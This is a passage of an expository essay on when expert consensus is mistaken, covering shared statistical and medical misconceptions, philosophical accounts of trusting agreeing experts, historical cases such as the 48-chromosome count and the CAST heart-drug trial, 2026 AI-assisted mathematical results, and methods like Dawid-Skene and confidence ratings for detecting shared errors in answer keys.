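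The chance that psychologists are wrong when they reject the null hypothesis depends partly on how many of the treatments they test work, which a p-value doesn't measure. Suppose they test 1,000 treatments, of which 900 do nothing and 100 work. Of the useless treatments, 1%, or nine, will reach a p-value of 0.01 or lower by luck. If the experiments are sensitive enough for half of the working treatments to reach the same level, that adds 50. The psychologists then reject the null hypothesis 59 times and are wrong nine times, or 15% of the time. If only ten of the 1,000 treatments worked, there would be about ten false alarms and five real effects, so with the same cut-off they would be wrong two times out of three.

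Gigerenzer, Krauss and Vitouch (2004), in *The Null Ritual*, give the results from six German universities, alongside those of an earlier British study by Michael Oakes:

| Group | Accepted at least one false statement | Accepted the "wrong decision" statement |
|---|---|---|
| 44 psychology students, Germany | 100% | 68% |
| 39 lecturers and professors not teaching statistics, Germany | 90% | 67% |
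| 30 statistics teachers, Germany | 80% | 73% |
| Academic psychologists, UK | 97% | 86% |

The right-hand column shows that the teachers shared errors. The middle column, which people usually cite, doesn't show this, since each teacher could have accepted a different false statement. If a test maker picked two of these statistics teachers at random and asked them about the "wrong decision" statement, both would accept it about 53% of the time (0.73²) and both would reject it about 7% of the time (0.27²). When they agreed, they would be wrong 88% of the time, which makes the statement a misconception question even for people who teach statistics.

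Another of the six statements was that the result gives you the probability of the null hypothesis being true. Only 17% of the statistics teachers accepted it, so two teachers who agreed about it would be right 96% of the time. But Gigerenzer and colleagues point out that the two statements mean essentially the same thing. Rejecting the null hypothesis is wrong only if the null hypothesis is true, so anyone who knew one probability would know the other. Most of the teachers therefore accepted a mistake that they rejected when it was worded differently. A blind spot can evidently be so narrow that whether experts make the mistake may depend on how the question is phrased.

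Gigerenzer and colleagues trace the misreadings to the first textbooks that introduced psychologists to these tests, including J. P. Guilford's widely read *Fundamental Statistics in Psychology and Education* (1942). Guilford moved between correct and incorrect descriptions, sometimes within the same discussion.

Newer books are no better. *Failing Grade* (Cassidy, Dimova and colleagues, 2019) examined 30 introductory psychology textbooks, including the best-sellers in the United States and Canada. Of the 28 that defined or explained statistical significance, 25 got it wrong. Most made the same mistake. Of the 25 books that gave a formal definition, 20 gave some version of the claim that a significant result has less than a 5% likelihood of being due to chance. But the calculation of a p-value assumes that only chance is at work, so the p-value can't be the probability that this assumption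 is true.

Neither study tracked whether anyone learned the fallacy from a textbook, and the German lecturers didn't learn statistics from books published 15 years later. Cassidy and colleagues offer two explanations for the uniformity. Textbook authors may have drawn on similar sources, or the fallacy may be especially tempting to anyone who has to explain significance to a beginner. In the second case, authors could arrive at it independently.

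Recruiting experts from a different university or country apparently wouldn't help much. British psychologists did no better than German ones. In Israel, Ruma Falk and Charles Greenbaum gave a similar question to students who had read a well-known article warning against these misreadings. The right answer was that none of the statements was correct, and only 13% of the students chose it, though it was listed as an option.

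A different discipline looks more promising. Haller and Krauss's statistics teachers taught psychologists. A mathematical statistician, who works with the formal definition of a p-value every day, would be much less likely to make the mistake, but this is a guess because none of these studies tested mathematical statisticians. The test maker would also have to know the difference between the two kinds of expert, because "statistics teacher" looks like the right qualification for this question.

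### Errors that come naturally

In 1978 Ward Casscells and colleagues asked 60 students and staff at Harvard Medical School how likely it is that someone who tests positive for a disease has it, if nothing else is known about the person. The disease affects one person in 1,000, and the test wrongly comes back positive in 5% of healthy people.

Suppose 1,000 people take the test and it never misses a real case. The one person with the disease tests positive, and so do 5% of the 999 healthy people, or about 50. Only one of these 51 positive results is correct, so the chance that someone who tests positive has the disease is about 2%. Eleven of the 60 got this right. The most common answer, given by 27, was 95%.

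Arjun Manrai and colleagues repeated the question at a single hospital in 2014, when most of the people they asked would have trained long after the first study. The results hardly changed. Of 61 people, 14 were right and 27 gave the same wrong answer as before, 95%. *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math*, in Science News, notes that 95% is the test's accuracy and doesn't account for how rare the disease is. Two of these respondents, asked separately, would have been far more likely to agree on 95% than on the correct answer, 2%.

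*Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians*, a survey of how well clinicians judge their own grasp of statistics, reports that they often confuse the chance that a sick person tests positive with the chance that a person who tests positive is sick. In earlier research, clinicians given the information in its usual form found the right answer only 10% of the time. It's unlikely that anyone taught them this mistake. Psychologists who misread p-values make much the same mistake when they take the probability of the data given a hypothesis for the probability of the hypothesis given the data. So the p-value error in textbooks may have started as a natural one that authors wrote down and students had no reason to doubt.

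Doctors in another country probably overestimate the chance of disease too. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* covers 414 family physicians in five districts of Istanbul. Their median estimate of the probability that a patient had breast cancer, before any test, was 10%, while the evidence-based figure was 0.2%. For cervical cancer, their median estimate was 5% instead of 0.01%. This is a different mistake, since the Harvard question told people how common the disease was. But both mistakes make the final estimate too high, and doctors who make both will be even further off.

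Presenting the problem as counts of people, as in the calculation above, instead of as percentages helps, but not enough. According to *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, this format has improved success rates, yet a meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs found that 76% of participants, including medical professionals, still calculated the probability incorrectly. An epidemiologist would be a better recruit than a doctor from another hospital, because epidemiologists routinely do this calculation in their work.

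Some intuitions seem to persist even in people explicitly trained to reject them. The sentence "Trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe" is false, because trees release oxygen as a by-product of making sugar and would do so even if there were no animals. Psychologists call this kind of explanation teleological because it explains something by its purpose. Kelemen, Rottman and Seston (2013), in *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies*, asked physicists, chemists and geologists to judge such sentences as true or false, and put some of the scientists under time pressure. Those scientists accepted more of the false explanations. Their accuracy on other kinds of sentence fell less, so haste alone can't explain the result.

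Kelemen and colleagues also tested humanities scholars, who were no more prone to these explanations than the scientists were. This suggests that scientific training does not cure the habit, and that a panel of both scientists and humanities scholars would offer little protection against this error.

Growing up in a different country also seems to offer little protection against the mistake. To test whether the intuition comes from living among people who believe in a creator, Rottman, Zhu and colleagues (2017), in *Cultural influences on the teleological stance*, gave the task to 105 students in Beijing, who reported very little belief in gods. Students in the hurried group had at most 5.3 seconds per sentence, barely enough to read it and respond. They accepted 14% more of the false teleological sentences than students with unlimited time, but made only 6% more errors on the other sentences.

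That gap barely reached the usual threshold for significance, and Rottman and colleagues mention that one unpublished attempt at the task failed to replicate the effect, while several others succeeded. They also found some signs that Chinese culture weakens the tendency when people have time to think. In the same sample, students who knew more biology and geoscience accepted fewer of the false sentences, so knowledge of the topic may matter more than where a person comes from.

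### Published numbers

Physicists who measure a constant usually know what value others have published. They will look hard for a fault in the apparatus if their own result is far from that value, but may stop looking if it is close. The results will then drift towards the published number even if each laboratory works honestly and separately.

In 1941 the physicist Raymond Birge reviewed the measurements of the speed of light and recommended 299,776 kilometres per second, give or take 4. The modern value is 299,792.458, so his figure was off by about four times the stated uncertainty. In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (1986), Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff found that physicists had consistently underestimated their errors, both in individual measurements and in recommended values.

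This pattern fits anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a number one has already seen, but doesn't prove it. Physicists could each be overconfident about their own equipment without paying attention to one another's results. Anchoring would explain why the results also cluster around the same wrong value.

Repeating a measurement in another laboratory or country is a weak safeguard here because physicists everywhere consult the same tables. Using a new method is better. By 1950 Louis Essen had used microwaves in a metal cavity to measure the speed of light as 299,792.5 kilometres per second, very close to the modern value. Physicists can also hide the final number from themselves until they have finished checking the analysis, so that they can't stop checking when the result matches what they expect.

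### Were these people really experts, and were they really trying?

A sceptic could say that the mistakes in these studies came mostly from people who were in a hurry or working outside their specialism. The experiment with teleological sentences clearly did rush people, since it set a time limit on purpose. A scientist with an hour to check a question about trees and oxygen will probably get it right. The experiment is good evidence that the intuition persists despite training, but poor evidence of what a careful validator would write.

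Although doctors aren't statisticians and a short quiz isn't a consultation, the disease question is a fairer test than it looks. Interpreting test results is part of a doctor's job, and a test maker who needed an answer to a question about diagnosis would very likely ask a doctor.

Knight and Leveson's programmers were students, and most had less than a year of work experience outside their degrees. The Shape of Code notes that programmers in later studies had much lower error rates. But the students took their time, spending an average of about 16 hours designing their programs and 27 hours debugging and testing them. The most experienced real-time programmer among them had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and at Oak Ridge, and that person's program also shared several faults with the others.

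The objection is weakest against the p-value studies. The German teachers answered questions about a subject they taught, and textbook authors have months to check a definition and editors to help. More time does little for someone who clearly remembers the wrong definition, because the question doesn't feel difficult.

A better objection is that the researchers picked questions they expected people to get wrong. Haller and Krauss used six misreadings that were already well known, and Casscells and colleagues chose a disease so rare that the intuitive answer was absurd. A test maker therefore can't use the error rates from these studies to estimate how many misconception questions to expect among several hundred ordinary ones. The studies also leave out any shared mistake that nobody has noticed yet, since researchers can only design a question to expose a mistake when they know the right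 answer themselves.

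## Which expert consensuses deserve trust?

It is easy to show that experts share a mistake if you know the right answer, but a test maker who has only the experts' answers must decide whether to trust their agreement without being able to judge the subject. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, calls people in this position novices and traces their problem to Plato, who asked whether an ordinary person could tell a real doctor from a pretender.

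### Does one more expert add anything?

Goldman imagines a guru whose followers adopt every opinion the guru holds. A novice who has heard the guru's view learns nothing more about whether it is true by hearing it from a thousand followers.

A short calculation shows how far this reaches. Suppose an expert would accept a certain claim 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. Learning that the expert accepts it multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.8/0.2 = 4, which takes a novice from even odds to 80% confidence. A second expert's agreement then multiplies the odds by

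P(second agrees | first accepts, claim true) / P(second agrees | first accepts, claim false)

A blind follower agrees with the first expert whether the claim is true or false, so both probabilities are 1 and the odds don't change. The odds also don't change if the second expert agrees only 90% or 40% of the time, as long as the rate is the same whether the claim is true or false. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". If the second expert agrees 90% of the time when the claim is true but only 60% when it is false, the odds rise to 4 × 1.5 = 6 and the novice's confidence rises to 86%.

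A second expert's agreement therefore adds evidence only if that expert is more likely to disagree when the first is wrong than when the first is right. Goldman says the second expert can provide such evidence by reaching the conclusion through a separate route, such as another experiment, or by looking hard for flaws in the first expert's reasons and finding none. A chemist who recites the pKa of water from a memorized table has neither reached the value independently nor checked the reasons for it.

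Goldman concludes that when experts are divided, the smaller group sometimes deserves more trust. If creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, a novice who knew how each group forms its beliefs still shouldn't side with the creationists. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that novices may presume that experts formed their views independently, and so side with the majority, until they have evidence otherwise. That presumption looks weak for panels of experts, because psychologists and doctors who never conferred have often settled on the same wrong answer.

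Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, grants that siding with the larger group is often a bad idea, but argues that people who merely follow an expert can still add evidence. His example, described in Alves and Posselt's survey of the debate, *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, is a weather forecaster whose forecast is repeated by sensible people. They may be bad at predicting the weather but good at choosing forecasters. Their trust is evidence that this forecaster has a good record, even though none of them would have caught an error in today's forecast.

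In 2013 the philosopher Jennifer Lackey also argued that dependent opinions can count. Barnett explains her argument with an example in which Chad copies Beth's answer in a logic exam. Chad's answer adds a little support to Beth's if he first checked her working, or at least satisfied himself that she is good at logic, but adds none if he would have copied anybody. Lackey attributes this lack of support to Chad's irrationality, and sees no need for a principle that dependent opinions are worthless.

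Barnett replies with a case in which everyone is rational. Dawn tells the sex of chickens from their head movements, while millions of other people go by the way chickens strut. Each method is right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies either one. When Dawn judges a chicken female and the millions judge it male, an onlooker should consider the two sexes equally likely. The millions have supplied only one piece of evidence, even if each of them discovered the method independently.

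Barnett also distinguishes Chad's opinion of Beth from Chad's answer. If Chad had vetted Beth and then missed the exam through illness, we would have just as much reason to trust Beth's answer, so Chad's copied answer adds no evidence beyond his vetting. The same distinction limits how useful Coady's and Lackey's arguments are to a test maker. A chemist's reliance on a textbook is decent evidence that the book is generally good, but hardly any evidence that it is right about water unless the chemist has checked that part.

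### What best explains the agreement?

Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, thinks that Goldman's test overlooks what communities of experts do well. Experts who argue with each other catch mistakes, and a large group can divide up work that no individual could finish, even though both make the members' opinions depend on one another. Miller asks instead what would best explain the agreement. The experts may agree because they know the answer, because they were lucky, because something misled them all (which Miller calls "epistemic misfortune"), or because they decided to present a united front. Leading American geneticists presented a united front in a 1956 report on atomic radiation. They hid major disagreements about safe doses, partly because they feared that physicists would claim the subject and partly because they thought the public couldn't cope with uncertainty.

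According to Miller, knowledge is the best explanation when three conditions hold together, each of them a matter of degree:

1. The experts share standards of evidence, formal methods and a basic picture of what they are studying, so that they really are agreeing about the same thing.
2. Varied lines of evidence appear to support the conclusion.
3. The people who agree are socially diverse.

The second condition comes from a dispute between two other philosophers, Miriam Solomon and Aviezer Tucker. Solomon argued from the history of science that different biases sometimes lead scientists to the same conclusion. Some favour a theory because it is simple, others because it suits their ideology or their pride, and together they produce a consensus that the evidence doesn't justify. Tucker replied that biases are unlikely to all favour the same conclusion in a large and varied group, so if such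 a group agrees without coercion, shared knowledge is the likely reason. Miller thinks Tucker's reply fails, and therefore considers the evidence as well as the people who agree.

In *What is future-proof science?*, Vickers (2022) advises outsiders to judge a claim by looking only at the scientists, not the evidence. Vickers considers a claim safe if at least 95% of a large, international and diverse scientific community would call it a scientific fact, and says that no claim meeting this standard has ever been overturned. On the Oxford University Press blog, Vickers adds that the consensus must be "born of scientific labour" and gives as examples that the Sun is a star and that continents drift. In Inverse, Vickers responds to the possible objection that such agreement is groupthink by saying that scientists agreed about continental drift before they had instruments that could observe it,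 and that observations with those instruments later confirmed it.

Vickers's standard is demanding, and a test maker with two or three validators can't tell whether a question meets it. The standard is also hard to check against history, because nobody asked the scientists of 1930 which claims they regarded as facts. Historians have to estimate, and after a consensus fails they can easily decide that it was never solid enough to meet the standard.

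### Forty-eight chromosomes

For more than 30 years, biologists believed that human cells have 48 chromosomes. The main authority was Theophilus Painter, a zoologist at the University of Texas, who published the figure in 1923. He had cut testicular tissue into thin slices and counted the chromosomes under a microscope. They lay in a tangle, so he had to judge whether a bent shape was one chromosome or two. In a preliminary report in 1921, he had written that the clearest cells showed only 46.

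Before Painter made his count, Hans von Winiwarter in Belgium had counted 47 chromosomes in men and 48 in women, and later researchers in the United States and Japan also arrived at 48. In 1952 the cell biologist T. C. Hsu described how a weak salt solution makes cells swell and spreads their chromosomes apart. This let him see the chromosomes far more clearly than Painter had, but he still reported the incorrect figure of 48.

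Joe Hin Tjio and Albert Levan, working in Sweden, published the correct human chromosome number, 46, in 1956. They combined Hsu's swelling method with a drug that halts cells mid-division, when the chromosomes are compact. They used cultured lung cells from embryos instead of sliced testes. The same year, Charles Ford and John Hamerton confirmed the number in testicular tissue, the kind Painter had used.

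There was no poll of biologists, but textbooks gave the human chromosome number as 48. People believed this so firmly that, according to Tjio and Levan, colleagues of theirs stopped studying liver cells from human embryos because they repeatedly counted 46 chromosomes and couldn't find all 48.

When biologists counted human chromosomes, a report of 46 was much stronger evidence than a report of 48. Lahno (2014), in *Challenging the majority rule in matters of truth*, points out that an expert's verdict may not carry the same authority in both directions. Suppose that a biologist who expected 48 would report 48 with probability 0.95 if it were correct, and 0.7 if the true number were 46. Each report of 48 multiplies the odds for 48 by only 1.36, while each report of 46 multiplies the odds for 46 by six. With these invented but not absurd numbers, two reports of 46 outweigh 11 reports of 48.

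Applying Miller's second condition would have given a warning here, because before the 1950s nearly all the evidence came from one kind of observation, with the same weakness each time. Vickers's standard is harder to apply, because thousands of biologists in many countries accepted the number but only a handful had counted. The standard probably failed if the relevant community is everyone who taught the figure, but if it is only those who looked, the community was too small to qualify. On the second reading, the case doesn't count against Vickers's standard, but an outsider who wants to use the standard has to find out who did the work, which is much of what Goldman wanted to know.

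### Heart drugs that worked on the wrong thing

Some people's hearts produce frequent extra beats after a heart attack, and doctors knew these patients were more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress extra beats very effectively, so many cardiologists inferred that they would save lives and prescribed them even to patients whose extra beats caused few or no symptoms.

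The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested the inference. It enrolled only patients whose extra heartbeats the drugs had already been shown to reduce, then randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). The investigators stopped this part of the trial early, in 1989, when the excess of deaths became clear.

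The trial's planners had thought harm so unlikely that their original design tested only for a benefit. Even so, cardiologists weren't unanimous. The trial took place because some of them had noticed that nobody had shown that the drugs prolonged life.

CAST is a harder case for Miller than the chromosome case, because the evidence seemed to converge. Patient records linked extra beats to sudden death, physiology offered a plausible mechanism, and studies showed that the drugs suppressed the extra beats. But none of this evidence measured whether treated patients lived longer. Cardiologists also had the shared standard that Miller's first condition requires. They broadly agreed that a drug worked if it suppressed the extra beats, but that standard was mistaken.

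Expert advice can be wrong even after trials have tested a treatment. In *A Comparison of Results of Meta-analyses of Randomized Control Trials and Recommendations of Clinical Experts*, Antman, Lau and colleagues (1992) pooled the trials of heart attack treatments year by year and compared the results with the recommendations in review articles and textbook chapters of the time. The pooled trials had favoured clot-dissolving drugs since the early 1970s, but most experts didn't recommend them for routine use until well into the 1980s. Some experts still recommended lidocaine, a heart rhythm drug, although the pooled trials showed no sign that routine use saved lives. A test maker in 1980 who based an answer key on textbooks, or on doctors who had read them, would have marked the better-supported answer wrong.

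### The gluon interaction that physicists had set aside

Gluons are the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists calculate the probability that particles interact in a given way from a quantity called a scattering amplitude. If the amplitude is zero, the interaction doesn't happen. Each gluon has one of two spin orientations, negative or positive helicity. At the simplest level of calculation, a standard textbook argument gives an amplitude of zero when one gluon has negative helicity and all the others have positive helicity.

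OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026) describes an exception to the textbook argument that a certain amplitude is zero. The argument assumes that the particles' directions and energies have no special alignment. Physicists from four institutions, working with OpenAI, identified an alignment for which the argument fails and showed that the amplitude there isn't zero.

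The human authors chose a case that the textbook argument left out and calculated the amplitudes by hand for up to six gluons, which gave very complicated expressions. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified these, found a pattern and proposed a formula for any number of gluons. Another version of GPT-5.2 arrived at the same formula and proved it in about 12 hours. The authors checked the formula against a standard step-by-step method for building up amplitudes.

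OpenAI says that "many physicists" expected the interaction not to occur, but it doesn't give a number. At least one prominent physicist, Nima Arkani-Hamed of the Institute for Advanced Study, had kept an open mind. He said he had become curious about these processes roughly 15 years earlier.

The mistake was one of scope, since the textbook argument still holds for ordinary alignments. The answer key would have been correct only if the question stated the assumption, which a careful physicist might have left out in 2025. More validators from the same field would probably not have objected, because they all made the same assumption. In Miller's terms, most of the agreement rested on a single line of argument, however many people had checked it.

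### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

A 3-SAT problem is a list of conditions, each on at most three yes-or-no variables. Solving it means finding out whether any choice of values satisfies them all. With *n* variables there are 2*ⁿ* choices to try. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, mentions a 1985 algorithm that reduces this to roughly 1.618*ⁿ* steps, and later ones brought the base down to about 1.31. All of them were still exponential, meaning that each added variable multiplied the work by a fixed factor.

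The Exponential Time Hypothesis is the conjecture that, for some fixed number δ above zero, no algorithm solves every 3-SAT problem in 2^(δ*n*) steps. The main evidence for it was that clever people had failed for decades to find a faster algorithm. Researchers also had a practical reason to adopt it, since they could use it to prove that many other problems were hard.

In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the exponential time hypothesis. For any ε above zero, there is an algorithm that takes about 2^(ε*n*) steps, multiplied by a factor that grows much more slowly. With 1,000 variables and ε = 0.01, the exponential part is 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, compared with about 2⁶⁹⁴ for the 1985 algorithm. The multiplying factor may make the new method too slow to ever use, but the hypothesis was about how the number of steps grows. Lance Fortnow (2026) reports in *The Exponential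 Time Refutation* that OpenAI's proof came with a machine-checked version and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

Complexity theory has unusually good records of what its experts believed. Gasarch's *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100* reports three polls on whether P equals NP, which asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. The share of respondents who answered that P and NP are different rose from 61% in 2002 to 83% in 2012 and 88% in 2019. The Exponential Time Hypothesis implies that they are different, so nobody could consistently be more confident of the hypothesis than of that answer. The 2019 poll had no question about the hypothesis itself. One respondent, Paul Beame, suggested adding it and its stronger version to the next poll, and thought it plausible that the stronger version was false.

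The complexity theorist Ryan Williams had estimated probabilities for the answers to such questions in *Some Estimated Likelihoods for Computational Complexity* (2019). The table lists his estimates beside Gasarch's results. The strong version of the hypothesis says, roughly, that as each condition involves more variables, no algorithm does much better than trying every possibility. The last row is about whether random choices help a computer with very little memory if errors are allowed in only one direction.

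| Statement | Williams's probability | Gasarch's 2019 poll | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P and NP are different | 80% | 88% of all respondents, 99% of experts | Open |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | 70% | Not asked | False |
| Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis | 25% | Not asked | False |
| Randomness adds nothing with very little memory | 95% | Not asked | True |

Someone who gives claims a 70% chance should expect three in ten of them to fail, so Williams's estimate was not a blunder. But an answer key would have hidden that doubt. If ten experts each thought the hypothesis 70% likely and had to mark it true or false, all ten would have marked it true, and their answers would have looked the same as those of ten experts who were certain.

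The first row shows that meeting Vickers's 95% threshold can depend on which experts are counted. The belief that P and NP are different misses the threshold among all 124 respondents but meets it among those whom Gasarch knew to have thought seriously about the problem. Even meeting it wouldn't satisfy Vickers, because believing a conjecture isn't the same as calling it a fact. Dmytro Taranovsky, who shared the majority view, commented that "we fundamentally do not understand computation".

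### Beliefs that held up

The Riemann hypothesis, the most famous conjecture in mathematics, was proved with AI in November 2026. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann studied a function that encodes how the prime numbers are distributed, and conjectured that all the interesting points where it equals zero lie on a single line. Before the proof, computers had checked more than 12 trillion of these points without finding an exception, and mathematicians had proved a close analogue of the hypothesis.

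Most number theorists seem to have believed the Riemann hypothesis. But J. E. Littlewood, one of the leading experts of the twentieth century, wrote in 1962 that he believed it was false, and Aleksandar Ivić published a paper in 2003 on reasons for doubting it. They had grounds for distrusting the computations that supported it. A related claim, the Mertens conjecture, had held for every number anyone had tried, but Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele proved it false in 1985. Gasarch's poll doesn't report how many respondents believed the Riemann hypothesis. Four named it as the open problem they most wanted to see solved, but they may have expected either a proof or a disproof.

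Also in November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP and VNP are different, as Scott Aaronson (2026) recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The determinant of a square table of numbers is a sum of many products, some with a plus sign and some with a minus sign. The permanent is the sum of the same products with only plus signs. There are fast ways to calculate a determinant, but the new proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent must grow faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

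No poll asked about this directly either, but one of Gasarch's questions comes close. In 2000 Peter Bürgisser showed that if VP and VNP are the same and a generalized form of the Riemann hypothesis holds, then reasonably small circuits can solve every problem like 3-SAT. In 2019, 90 of 99 respondents said such circuits don't exist. Any of them who also accepted the generalized hypothesis were logically committed to VP and VNP being different. That suggests a large majority believe the two differ, though fewer than 95%.

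The classification of finite simple groups is a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of symmetry in finite systems. Daniel Gorenstein announced in 1983 that the classification was complete, but one large case was unfinished. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith settled that case in 2004 with a proof of more than a thousand pages. For two decades, many mathematicians had believed that a true theorem was fully proved when it was not.

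In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the whole argument, which took up some 15,000 pages in the original. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of AI agents completed the work in 24 days and found errors in the published proofs, most of them minor, but the theorem held. An answer key based on the experts' consensus would have had the correct list of groups all along, but it would have contained mistakes if it had also covered each step of the published reasoning.

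### Why these cases don't give an error rate

Four consensuses failed here and three held up, but these cases are too unrepresentative to show how often experts who agree are wrong. The chromosome count and the heart drugs are famous because they failed, and historians have little reason to write about a species whose chromosomes were counted correctly the first time. The confirmed cases are just as unrepresentative, because AI companies took them on because the problems were famous, and mathematicians had already tested the conjectures for decades.

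Experts' track record is also misleading when right and wrong answers get settled at different rates. Suppose experts agree on 1,000 answers, of which 950 are right and 50 are wrong. If 40% of the wrong answers eventually come to light, and researchers conclusively confirm only 2% of the right ones, the record will show 20 failures and 19 successes. About half of all agreed answers will seem wrong, when the true figure is 5%. If wrong answers are instead exposed less often than right ones are confirmed, experts will seem more reliable than they are.

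There was good reason to expect such a distortion for the Exponential Time Hypothesis. One sufficiently fast algorithm would refute it, whereas a proof would have to rule out every such algorithm and would also settle P versus NP. Gasarch asked people who believed that P and NP are different to imagine three trusted experts telling them that the question had been settled, but not how. Of 89 respondents, 17 switched to thinking that P equals NP, because a clever algorithm could turn up tomorrow while a proof that none exists seemed very far away. Gasarch would have switched too, and was surprised that so few did.

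The cases also differ in how certain the experts claimed to be. Textbooks stated the chromosome number as a fact, while Williams gave the Exponential Time Hypothesis a 70% chance. Counting both as failed consensuses treats a confident error the same as an openly uncertain guess.

Even Vickers's perfect record doesn't give us a failure rate unless we know how many claims qualified. If historians had drawn 100 such claims at random and found no failures, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%. With 1,000 claims, the limit would be about 0.3%. Neither figure would account for mistakes that nobody has discovered yet.

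Vickers, Adamo and colleagues have begun to build an international network for regularly surveying the world's scientists (*Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion*, 2024). The surveys would at least record what experts believe before anyone finds out whether they are right. To get an error rate, someone would then have to settle a random sample of the questions, including those of no interest to journals or AI companies.

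## Can a shared mistake be detected from the experts' answers alone?

Proving a theorem or running a trial to settle one test question can take years, so a test maker would much rather find shared mistakes in the answers already collected. A very small test shows why this is hard. Three experts answer four multiple-choice questions:

| Question | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Ground truth, story 1 | Ground truth, story 2 |
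|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | B | B | B | B |
| 2 | A | A | C | A | A |
| 3 | D | D | D | D | D |
| 4 | C | C | C | C | A |

In story 1, the experts know that the answer to question 4 is C. In story 2, they all learned that it is C, but they are wrong. Suppose that in either story each expert chooses C 95% of the time, allowing for slips. The chance that all three choose C is then 0.95³, or 86%, in both stories. Seeing their answers multiplies the odds between the stories by 0.86/0.86 = 1, which leaves them unchanged. Anyone who gave the misconception a one in ten chance beforehand should still give it one in ten, even after hearing from a thousand experts.

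In the earlier example with 20 experts, unanimity shifted the odds only because the example assumed that experts agree more closely on misconceptions than on right answers. Without that assumption, a test maker might notice that experts agree more closely on some questions than on others, but still wouldn't know which group contains the misconceptions.

The test maker needs more than the experts' answers to tell whether they agree because they are right or because they share a mistake. The experts could supply this extra information, for example by rating their confidence or explaining their answers.

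### Estimating each expert's accuracy

In medicine, several clinicians may record the same fact about a patient when nobody knows the true value. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each clinician's error rates anyway. For a set of questions, the method works like this:

1. Guess the right answers from the votes. If two of three experts say yes, treat yes as two-thirds likely.
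2. Take those guesses as correct for now, and work out how often each expert gives each answer when the truth is yes and when it is no. Also work out how common each true answer is.
3. Recalculate the probability of each answer to each question, giving more weight to experts who seem more accurate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Toloka, a company that collects labels from crowds of workers, still offers the method in its software. The method can do better than a majority vote. Suppose it estimates that one expert is right 90% of the time and two others 60% of the time. If the first says yes and the others say no, and both answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds of yes are 9 / (1.5 × 1.5) = 4. The method therefore gives yes as the answer, against the majority, with 80% confidence.

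Multiplying the odds in this way is valid only if the experts' errors are independent given the true answer. Shared misconceptions violate that assumption, and the method can then give higher accuracy estimates to the experts who hold them. In a hypothetical test, five doctors answer 90 ordinary questions and 10 misconception questions, all yes-or-no. Each doctor is right on 90% of the ordinary questions. On the other ten, four doctors give the same wrong answer and the fifth is right. The fifth doctor's true accuracy is 91%, and the others' is 81%. But the method treats the popular answer as correct on those ten questions, so it estimates roughly 81% for the fifth doctor and 91% for the others. With these estimates, the odds in favour of the wrong answer on each misconception question are about 2,450 to one.

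A test maker might notice that the fifth doctor disagrees with all the others on about 16 questions, while each of the others does so on about six. But the pattern would be the same if the fifth doctor had a misconception about ten questions that the other four got right.

### Confidence

Experts might feel less sure of a misconception than of something they know. The psychologist Asher Koriat had 41 students answer 105 general-knowledge questions, each with two options, and rate their confidence from 50% (a guess) to 100%. *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers* (Koriat, 2008) reports that a clear majority chose the right answer on 35 questions and the wrong one on 13. On those 13, the students were right only 22.9% of the time, but their average confidence was 69.2%.

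Students were more confident when they gave the popular answer, whether it was right or wrong, although none of them knew what the others had chosen. The more knowledgeable half of the students showed the same pattern. Students also gave the popular answer faster, so neither confidence nor response time would have exposed the misconceptions.

The one faint clue to a shared mistake was the gap between confidence in the popular answer and confidence in the unpopular one. Among questions with majorities of similar size, this gap was 15.8 percentage points when the majority was right and 4.8 points when it was wrong. In principle a test maker could look for unusually small gaps, but this would take many respondents per question, including some who disagreed with the majority. Overall confidence was little help, since it averaged 69.8% when the majority was right and 67.8% when it was wrong.

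Koriat proposes that people with similar experience share a stock of clues about a question. Each person recalls a few of these clues, picks the answer that most of them support, and feels confident if they agree. The more confident person is more likely to be right when people choose between Oslo and Copenhagen as the capital of Norway, but more likely to be wrong when they choose between Canberra and Sydney as the capital of Australia.

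Deferring to the most confident person is risky when most people share a mistake. Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, paired up people who had separately judged which of two lines was longer or which of two shapes was larger, and took the more confident person's answer each time. On questions that most people got right, this gave 85.9% correct answers, compared with 82.5% for the better member of each pair. On questions that most people got wrong, it gave 19.9%, below even the worse member's 25.2%. Choosing the less confident person's answer would have worked better on those questions, but someone who doesn't know the answers can't tell when to do so. The British Psychological Society reported that the psychologist Ralph Hertwig considered this an important open question.

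The same thing happens with specialists. Litvinova and colleagues analysed 102 radiologists who judged up to 109 mammograms twice, three to nine months apart, with true diagnoses established by follow-up research. The more the radiologists agreed about a mammogram, the more confident each of them was and the more likely to give the same diagnosis months later, whether or not the majority was right. A second dataset, of physicians judging images of the lower spine, suggested the same pattern but is weaker evidence because the majority was seldom wrong. Asking an expert the same question twice therefore detects slips and borderline cases reasonably well but misconceptions poorly.

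### Predictions of other people's answers

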